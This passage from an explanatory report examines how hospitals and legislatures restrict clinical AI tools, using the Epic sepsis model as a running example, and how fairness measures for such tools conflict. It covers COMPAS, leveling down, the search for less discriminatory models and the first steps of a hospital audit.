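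The point about different users is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the model's performance. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than the two thirds of cases it already did, and the 0.63 summarizes performance across all thresholds. Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee, not the researchers, had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The researchers had described the same 183 patients less favorably, as 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

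Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new version, released in 2022, used an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before clinical use.

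*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it to local data. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

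| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The model's flags were correct less often at Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which by itself would make flags correct more often. The model was much worse at Michigan at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

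Even the prevalence figure depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases. Under Epic's definition, the revised model scored 0.89 in the study's hospitals. That fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. The new model is clearly better than the old one, but some of its apparent performance may still come from what clinicians have already noticed. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites. Their study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

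### Six ways to restrict a tool

The mildest restriction is a written statement of what a tool is for and where people shouldn't use it. Developers usually write this statement, and a hospital can adopt a narrower one for its own staff. Professional bodies could do more. Jercich quotes the Michigan researchers as advising organizations that write national guidelines to make formal recommendations about these algorithms.

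California will require such statements. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that from January 1, 2027, the state law SB 503 will require developers of AI tools for clinical decisions to tell hospitals and practices the tools' intended uses and foreseeable risks. Developers must also supply summaries of the training data and tests, and advice on how to use and monitor the tool. These disclosures will replace some of the information that hospitals elsewhere will lose when the federal source attributes disappear. A statement of intended use only restricts people who read it, so hospitals often need the software to enforce the limits.

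Hospitals can restrict a tool's use by excluding some groups of patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its revised sepsis score during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because early scores are erratic. A hospital can also exclude groups for which it has too little evidence. The Massachusetts test included 1,397 obstetric admissions but only one case of sepsis, which was too few to show whether the tool works for those patients.

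Staff need to understand the risk of excluding patients from a tool. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was ready. A nurse would be making a serious mistake to take the absence of an alert as good news. Drawing blood sooner would shrink the excluded group and may work better than a warning on the screen.

Hospitals mostly set their own thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Hospitals can also use a low threshold for a dedicated team and a higher one for busy ward staff, as Epic suggests. A related setting silences repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues estimate that this would greatly reduce alerts, though the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

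A hospital can also limit what a score may trigger, based on the tool's accuracy. The revised sepsis model would interrupt staff with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The number falls to 4 to 8 when counting patients who developed sepsis at any time during their hospital stay, which Wong and colleagues think could be good enough for a watchlist. Giving antibiotics automatically would require far greater accuracy. Legislatures can also impose such limits, and courts have done so for risk scores in sentencing.

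An expiry date keeps a tool from staying in use just because nobody has reviewed it. A hospital might approve a tool for one year, then turn it off unless someone presents recent results that justify keeping it. In August 2025, three years after Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organizations were still running the original. Some may have lacked the staff to train the new version on their own data, but a renewal deadline would at least have required them to discuss it. The hospital should schedule the review well before the deadline, so that patients don't lose a good tool because of late paperwork.

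As a last resort, professionals can withdraw a tool. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the original sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. Tuning out alerts is also a kind of withdrawal, but it is worse than turning them off because each doctor does it alone and nobody records it.

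A tool is harder to withdraw once people rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run silent trials of both versions, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital should therefore decide before launch how staff would look for sepsis without the software.

### Laws that reserve decisions for licensed people

State legislatures have mostly limited what a tool's output may trigger, mainly in health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025 to health plans and disability insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field must make the decision, after considering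 the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

The act also bars the tool from basing a determination solely on data about groups of patients. The insurer must periodically review how the tool performs and revise it, and state regulators can inspect it. A health plan's written refusal of a doctor's request must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which makes it harder for the plan to blame the software.

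Regulators check health plans' compliance during regular surveys and can impose administrative penalties for each failure. According to CalMatters, a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. The California Medical Association backed the bill. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the association's president said AI should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion.

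Other states followed. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* lists Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas as doing so in 2025. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four of the laws passed in 2026.

| Law | What it forbids | What helps people check |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia SB 444, from January 2027 | AI refusing care before a human review in which a clinical peer takes part, or overriding that peer's judgment | The insurer's review plan must cover its AI, but it has no explicit duty to tell patients or doctors |
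| Iowa HF 2635, from July 2026 | AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | Written reasons, plus a statement of the reviewer's qualifications for the requesting doctor |
| Utah SB 319, from January 2027 | Reviewers relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, which would include an AI system's | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the state and on their websites |
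| Washington SB 5395, from June 2026 | Anyone but a licensed professional denying a request as medically unnecessary, or relying solely on AI to do so | State audits, and an annual report on the percentage of denials that AI aided |

If a law says AI may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal, an insurer could argue that it complied because a reviewer glanced at the AI's recommendation and clicked "agree". California and Washington make this argument harder by listing what the reviewer must consider, and Utah requires independent medical judgment. None of these rules guarantees a careful review, so Washington's annual figures may prove more useful than the prohibition. Maryland relies even more on results. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), the state's 2026 law requires quarterly reports of refusals and lets the insurance commissioner investigate sharp increases.

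Psychotherapy laws restrict treatment itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, says that a licensed therapist may not let AI do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate directly with clients as part of therapy
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
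- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help document it, the client must first be told in writing what the AI is for and agree to its use. The state's professional regulator can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, but the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the law applies to psychiatrists.

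A 2026 Colorado law prohibits insurers and two public health programs from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a client (summarized in Colorado General Assembly, 2026). It also bars insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary based solely on an AI system's output, without review by a licensed clinician or another competent regulated professional.

In September 2026, California widened its approach with AB 1979, which requires hospitals and medical practices to take reasonable steps from January 2027 to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI tools. But clinicians' right to disagree with a tool is still stronger than their protection from retaliation for overriding it, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have provided that protection. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law*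 (2026) reports his objection that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards.

### Could restrictions keep useful tools from patients?

A recent study of Epic's Deterioration Index gives some support to this objection. At Stanford, a high score prompts a nurse and doctor to confer. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey instead had the software notify a rapid response team automatically. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality fell by 18 percent. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports only an association, so other changes in care may explain part of it.

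The software only summoned clinicians directly, and they then decided what to do. If the hospital had required a ward nurse or doctor to confirm each alert first, it would have ruled out this arrangement and perhaps caused more deaths. A ban on automatic treatment would still have allowed it. The safest limits restrict actions that could harm a patient but allow a tool to summon help.

Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed another bill, SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. Illinois's ban on detecting emotions seems open to the same criticism, because it appears to cover software that reliably warns a therapist about a client's despair, even if the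 therapist checks every warning.

The insurance laws are easier to defend because they mainly restrict refusals. Iowa lets AI do the first review of a request, so insurers can still use it to speed up approvals. Human review could delay a disputed request, but California limits that delay to five business days for most advance requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

Before switching off a tool that makes many mistakes, a hospital has to compare the benefit it would lose with the work it would save. At Michigan, the original sepsis model flagged about 6,900 hospital stays in ten and a half months and might have caught 183 patients whom staff would otherwise have missed, or roughly one for every 38 flagged stays. Switching it off would have been reasonable only if staff could have helped more patients with the time they spent on its alerts, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

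### Tools that practitioners adopt on their own

A hospital's thresholds and exclusions have no effect on a doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on a personal phone. No committee has approved that use, and the hospital has no log of the question or the answer. The hospital can't set an expiry date for software it doesn't know the doctor is using. The doctor may also be sending confidential information to a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

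Rules for practitioners can cover this kind of use. The Illinois law holds therapists fully responsible for the AI's outputs and for how they use data, whether an employer bought the tool or the therapist downloaded it at home. Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a similar new law that prohibits California lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

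These rules are hard to enforce because private use leaves few traces. Illinois's consent requirement helps a little, because clients who receive the written notice know that their therapist uses AI and can complain. But it covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, so a therapist who described a client to a chatbot afterward could easily go undetected.

A hospital or law firm that simply bans outside tools may make staff more likely to hide their use. It would probably learn more by asking staff, without threatening punishment, which tools they use and for what. Some of these tools will be worth testing and approving. Staff may use others because the official software lacks something they need, such as a quick way to check a drug interaction, and the institution can then offer a safer tool for the same job. It still needs a few firm rules, such as a ban on entering identifiable patient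 records into unapproved software, and they should be short enough for a doctor to remember during a shift.

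## How is disparate impact measured, and can it be removed?

Pasquale also wanted professionals to be able to demand outputs that avoid disparate impacts. A hospital that makes this demand has to tell the developer what to measure. Several measures are reasonable, but it may be mathematically impossible for a tool to do well on all of them.

### Five ways to compare two groups

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which discharged patients a nurse should visit at home, and tests it on two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 200 patients need a visit, compared with 400 in group B. The tool flags 250 patients in group A and 500 in group B.

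| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Sensitivity | flagged people in need ÷ everyone in need | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged people in need ÷ everyone flagged | 150 ÷ 250 = 60% | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged people not in need ÷ everyone not in need | 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5% | 200 ÷ 600 = 33.3% |

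Patients who need a visit are equally likely to get one in either group, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But among patients who don't need a visit, those in group B are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. Group B also gets twice as many visits overall.

American employment law has traditionally measured disparate impact by comparing selection rates. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces federal job discrimination law. Agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the example the ratio is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, so the tool would fail. The rule is only a rough screen. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant,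 and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers of people.

Anyone with a list of the tool's decisions can calculate selection rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that accuracy is harder to check once a tool is in use. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But selection rates don't account for need. Group B gets twice as many visits because twice as many of its patients need one. Unless the tool became more accurate, the hospital could raise the ratio to 0.8 only by visiting more healthy people in group A or fewer sick people in group B.

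The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule even for hiring. By October 2026 it had sent the White House a plan to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported in July that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027.

The fifth measure, calibration, applies to scores instead of flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score as well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be true cases whichever group they belong to:

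P(need | score = s, group A) = P(need | score = s, group B), for every score s

Calibration resembles equal predictive value, but a calibrated score can still have different predictive values for two groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of patients who score 60 need a visit, and 90 percent of patients who score 90 do. If everyone flagged in group A scored 60, while half of those flagged in group B scored 60 and half scored 90, the predictive value would be 60 percent for group A and 75 percent for group B.

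### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rates in the example could not have been equal. To see why, write p for the share of a group that needs a visit. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × sensitivity. Those correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who don't need a visit gives an identity that Chouldechova uses:

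FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 12.5 percent for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 33.3 percent for group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends only on how common the need is. When need differs between groups, a tool therefore cannot have equal predictive value, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates for both, unless it makes no false positives or finds nobody in need.

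The hospital could force the false positive rates to match, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept predictive value at 60 percent and cut group B's false positive rate to 12.5 percent, sensitivity in group B would fall to 28 percent. The tool would then miss nearly 290 of the 400 people in group B who need a visit, up from 100.

A more accurate tool makes the conflict smaller. If predictive value rose to 90 percent in both groups and sensitivity stayed at 75 percent, the false positive rates would be 2.1 percent in Group A and 5.6 percent in Group B. Group B's rate would still be 2.7 times as high, so a hospital looking only at the ratio would miss that the gap had shrunk from 21 percentage points to less than four.

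Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Scores mean what they appear to mean in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 are true cases.
- True cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.

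The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal rates of true cases or the score predicts perfectly. Under the first condition, the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so the group's average score is p, its rate of true cases. Let y be the average score of true cases and x the average score of everyone else. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). In the example, x is 0.25 × (1 − y) for group A and 0.667 × (1 − y) for group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

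Accepting small differences doesn't avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, so a hospital that switches the tool off and relies on doctors' own risk estimates faces the same conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

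A dispute over COMPAS brought this conflict to light. The tool, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the scores at sentencing, with cautions. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

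| | 3,696 Black defendants | 2,454 White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (missed cases) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe said it "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. It argued that the right test was predictive value, and that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row confirms. An earlier Northpointe study found that COMPAS correctly ranked 69 percent of pairs of White defendants and 67 percent of pairs of Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were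 lower but also nearly equal, at 62.5 and 62.3 percent.

The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that one side's figures largely explained the other's, because a tool with equal predictive values for two groups that reoffend at different rates must have unequal error rates. Moving the cutoff did not remove the imbalance. She also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one, while holding predictive value at 59 percent for both groups, would require COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28 percent.

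The unequal errors can still cause harm. Suppose a rating of higher risk adds 12 months to a sentence. Chouldechova's formula multiplies this extra penalty by the difference in false positive rates to get the average difference in punishment among people who do not reoffend. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 12 × 0.214, or about 2.6 months, longer on average than their White counterparts. A more accurate tool would have had a smaller gap. Chouldechova found that part of the gap remained after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

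The exact percentages may be off because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year data. The algebra doesn't depend on them. A more serious problem is that the records show arrests and charges, which are a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so many people who reoffend must appear in the data as not having done so. If police catch Black offenders more often than White ones, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the recorded gap between 51 and 39 percent, and neither side's comparison is reliable.

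### Choosing the measure is a professional judgment

A developer can calculate every measure in the table but can't say which of them matters most, because that depends on what happens to people after the tool flags them.

When a flag leads to a nurse's visit, the people most harmed are those who need a visit and don't get one. The hospital should therefore compare sensitivity, and by that measure the home-visit tool treats both groups equally. Its extra false positives in group B take up some nursing time and lead to a few unnecessary conversations. If the hospital instead used the same flag to refuse patients an early discharge, a false positive would keep a healthy person in the hospital, and this would happen far more often to people in group B. Chouldechova makes the same distinction for risk scores in criminal justice. Her analysis of penalties does not apply to a tool that probation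 officers use to direct help to people at high risk, because a high score may benefit those people.

Many medical flags can both help and harm. A sepsis alert may lead to antibiotics that save one patient but give another, who never had sepsis, only side effects, so somebody who has seen both outcomes should weigh them. Other measures matter to particular users. A response team with time for ten patients a day cares about predictive value. A doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 30 percent" needs calibration, because otherwise the statement would be true for some groups and false for others. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if a score isn't calibrated in each group, its users have an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently depending on their group.

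Practitioners also have to judge whether the difference in need is real. Stroke risk, for example, rises with age, so a tool that flagged equal shares of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds would flag too many of the young or too few of the old. An apparent difference can also come from the label, as when the care-management score treated low spending on Black patients as a sign of good health.

In the home-visit example, suppose 400 people in group A need a visit, as in group B, but doctors have recorded the need for only 200 of them. The tool flagged 100 of the 800 people recorded as not needing one. If it flagged the 200 unrecorded cases among them at the same rate, it caught 25. Added to the 150 recorded cases it flagged, that makes 175 of the 400 people in need, a true sensitivity of 44 percent instead of 75. An auditor working from the records would report equal sensitivity for both groups,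 even though the tool missed more than half the people in need in group A and a quarter of those in group B.

No fairness statistic can reveal this error, because they all use the same faulty label. The hospital would need outside evidence, such as examinations of a random sample of patients recorded as healthy. Someone would also first have to suspect a problem, perhaps a nurse who had noticed that patients from one neighborhood tend to arrive late and very sick.

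### Better labels, more data and different thresholds

When the label causes the disparity, changing it is the best remedy because it corrects what the tool is trained to predict. A hospital can cheaply count chronic conditions instead of spending from its existing records, but examining patients whom doctors have overlooked is slow and expensive. The new label can also be wrong, since people who see doctors less often have fewer recorded diagnoses.

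More data helps when a tool was trained on too few patients from a group to recognize illness in them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods of making diagnostic software fairer. Methods designed to improve results for the worst-served group did no better than simply balancing the training data between groups. That is encouraging for a hospital without specialist staff, but balancing still requires enough patients from each group. A rural hospital that treats few Native American patients would have to pool records with other hospitals, which raises costs and privacy questions. More data also won't correct a label that is wrong in the same way for every new patient.

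Setting a different threshold for each group is quick and needs no new model. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that accepting even a small difference in predictive value opened up a wide range of possible error rates, and separate thresholds are one way to reach them. But the same score would then lead to different care, so if two patients from different groups both scored 62, only one might get a visit. The software would also have to know each patient's group, which isn't always possible. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a study of medical imaging, notes that group labels are not part of an image.

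Of these remedies, setting a different threshold for each race carries the greatest risk of disparate treatment. Collecting more data from a neglected group and choosing a better label seem much safer, because the same rule then applies to every patient.

Even a neutral rule can raise a question about motive, however. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. The Justice Department now takes a broader view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the head of the EEOC, concludes that race-neutral actions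 are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance.

The opinion concerns employment and doesn't bind courts, but a hospital lawyer would probably read it alongside the health department's repeal of its own rules on discriminatory effects. The practical advice is to decide on medical grounds and write them down. A good reason to change a tool, and the one that matters to a doctor, is that "the old label missed sick patients", whereas "the old label selected too few Black patients" describes much the same fact but invites a challenge. Measuring results by group is different from acting on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools.

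### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A developer can also look for another version of the tool that works equally well with less disparity. This idea comes from disparate-impact lawsuits, in which a plaintiff can overcome a business-necessity defense by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact. Similarly, under the 1978 guidelines, employers choosing between two procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact.

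Software makes alternatives easier to find because training involves chance. If a developer trains a model twice on the same data, with a different random order or a different sample of cases, the two versions may be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes the resulting legal argument that, if many equally accurate models exist, a company can hardly say business necessity required the one with the larger disparity, so it should search among them before choosing one.

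Skeptics reply that such a search might never end, as another model could always be slightly better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The developer decides in advance what it costs to train one more model and how much a given reduction in disparity is worth, then continues as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost. The developer can't know the expected gain, but the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The developer can also show that limit to a court or a customer to justify ending the search.

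In tests on credit and housing data, the gains shrank quickly. After about 60 models, each new one improved the results by only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. So the amount of retraining needed seems modest for models of this kind. But the result only shows when to stop retraining with the same process. It doesn't show that the developer chose the right label, such as cost, or the right inputs, because every version uses the same ones.

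It is also easy to mistake an unusable model for a less discriminatory alternative. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves every past applicant who turned out well and every current applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Less extreme versions are hard to rule out by numbers alone, because a flexible model can memorize the cases it will be judged on. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts will need a standard of reasonableness, including whether the proposed alternative is much more complicated than the original. They also prove that finding a less discriminatory model can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to stop anyone in practice. In their experiments, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparity on new data without becoming less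 useful.

A hospital usually can't run this search itself. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both. The hospital can instead ask the developer how many versions it compared, which measure it used to compare them, and whether it tested the chosen version on patients whose data it hadn't used to make the choice. The hospital should insist on a measure that suits the tool. Most of this research tries to equalize selection rates, which would be the wrong aim for the home-visit tool, but the stopping rule also works for other measures, such as the gap in sensitivity.

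The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. But choosing a model to reduce disparate impact may also carry legal risk. A developer that picks one model from 60 because it has the smallest racial gap has arguably made a neutral choice for the purpose of altering racial balance. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing the model that finds the most sick patients in the group it serves worst, on the ground that missing a sick patient is a medical failure whoever the patient is. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this distinction.

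### Equality that makes everyone worse off

The hospital could equalize the false positive rates of its home-visit tool by flagging another 167 people in group A who don't need a visit, which would raise that group's rate to group B's 33.3 percent. Nobody in group B would be better off, and the predictive value in group A would fall from 60 to 36 percent, so most nurse visits there would go to people who don't need them. Flagging nobody would be even simpler, and would make sensitivity and the false positive rate zero in both groups.

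Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down." They argue that it happens because most fairness methods measure only the gap between groups, which can be narrowed by lowering the better figure as well as by raising the worse one. Zhang found that the chest X-ray methods that achieved equal performance did so by worsening performance for every group. A hospital that had demanded equal performance from its vendor could therefore have received software that missed more disease in every group of patients.

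*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to leveling down, which is older than machine learning, to philosophers including Derek Parfit, who asked what is good about reducing inequality if it only takes something away from the better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether leveling down might sometimes be justified, for instance to bring about social change. They conclude that it rarely is in practice and that developers don't collect the evidence they would need to defend it. The case for it looks especially weak in medicine, since failing to detect cancer in one group doesn't help patients in another.

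Some losses to a better-served group are not leveling down, though, because they make another group's gain possible. If a program has 100 places and a better label gives 20 of them to sicker patients, 20 other patients must lose theirs. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody. The kidney equation without race is harder to classify. It made estimates less accurate for other patients without making them much more accurate for Black patients, which looks like leveling down, but it may also allow some Black patients to get transplants sooner.

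To avoid leveling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor the tool must meet for every group. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 75 percent for each group, without reducing it for groups already above that level. *OxEnsemble* also considers floors more suitable than equality in safety-critical fields such as medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes another rule that requires equality only where no group would do better without it.

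Floors have drawbacks too. If the tool falls short in one group, the quickest fix is to lower the threshold for everybody, which finds more sick patients but also sends nurses to more healthy ones. A floor also permits inequality above it. A tool that found 76 percent of cases in one group and 95 percent in another would pass, and the first group could fairly object. Somebody also has to choose the number, though doctors can at least debate it in terms they know, such as how many missed cases they would accept from a laboratory test.

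### What a demand can coherently ask for

When groups really differ in need, neither a useful tool nor a doctor can produce equal results on every measure. A tool can select groups at equal rates, but only by ignoring some of that difference. The law has never required either kind of equality. Laufer and colleagues describe disparate impact doctrine as letting people challenge disparities that are unjustified or avoidable.

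Professionals can base their demands on the same idea. For the home-visit tool, the hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 75 percent in every group, measured against a label that its own clinicians have checked on a sample of patients. It might also ask the developer to show that no version of similar accuracy did noticeably better for the group with the lowest result. The hospital would publish the other measures by group so that people could question its choice. The tool would meet the sensitivity requirement despite its unequal false positive rates and a selection ratio far below four fifths.

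Results for small groups will often be uncertain. With 33 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 75 percent is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent, so the hospital can't say whether the tool passes or fails for that group. It can combine results from several years or several hospitals, and have clinicians review each missed case in the meantime.

The demand must also specify what the tool will be used for. If the hospital later wanted to use the same flag to help decide who may go home early, the right test might be a false positive rate no higher than 15 percent in any group. The tool would pass for group A, at 12.5 percent, but fail for group B, at 33.3 percent. The hospital could reasonably keep the tool for offering visits and forbid its use for delaying discharge.

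## How do hospitals audit the tools they use?

An audit is a planned test of a tool against stated criteria, with recorded results. For example, a hospital that requires a sensitivity of at least 75 percent in every group has to check whether the tool achieves it, and keep checking because patients, record keeping and software all change. No federal rule specifies how hospitals should audit a decision tool's accuracy, so they have developed their own procedures, with help from researchers and, since 2025, from the main body that accredits them.

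### From inventory to withdrawal

The table covers a tool, such as the home-visit score, from the day someone finds or requests it until the hospital turns it off.

| Step | What the clinician does | What the data scientist does | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Names the scores and alerts that affect decisions | Searches the record system for stored scores | A list of tools, each with an owner |
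| Request | States the decision to improve and the harm a wrong answer could do | Finds out what the tool predicts and how the developer tested it | A statement of intended use and expected benefit |
| Local validation | Checks a sample of labels against patients' charts and chooses the groups to compare | Runs the tool on past patients and measures the results | A report of results by group and threshold |
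| Silent trial | Judges whether the hidden flags would have come in time to help | Compares live inputs and scores with the archived ones | A log of hidden scores and later outcomes |
| Approval | Decides who will see the score and what they will do about it | Estimates the number of alerts and proposes limits for monitoring | A signed decision naming the version and threshold |
| Monitoring | Reports errors and reviews missed cases | Tracks inputs, alerts and accuracy | Dated results, incident reports and a log of updates |
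| Withdrawal | Plans how staff will work without the tool | Turns it off and checks that no other software depends on it | The date, the reason and the replacement plan |

The first step is to list the algorithms the hospital uses. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm as any quantitative information that someone gives a decision maker to inform a decision, which includes simple bedside scores. Many people don't think of the score they use as an algorithm, so the playbook recommends open-ended interviews with clinicians, managers, engineers and patients. It also suggests searching the record system for variable names that contain words such as "score", "index" or "risk". One senior executive, the "steward", should keep the list up to date with the help of a diverse committee.

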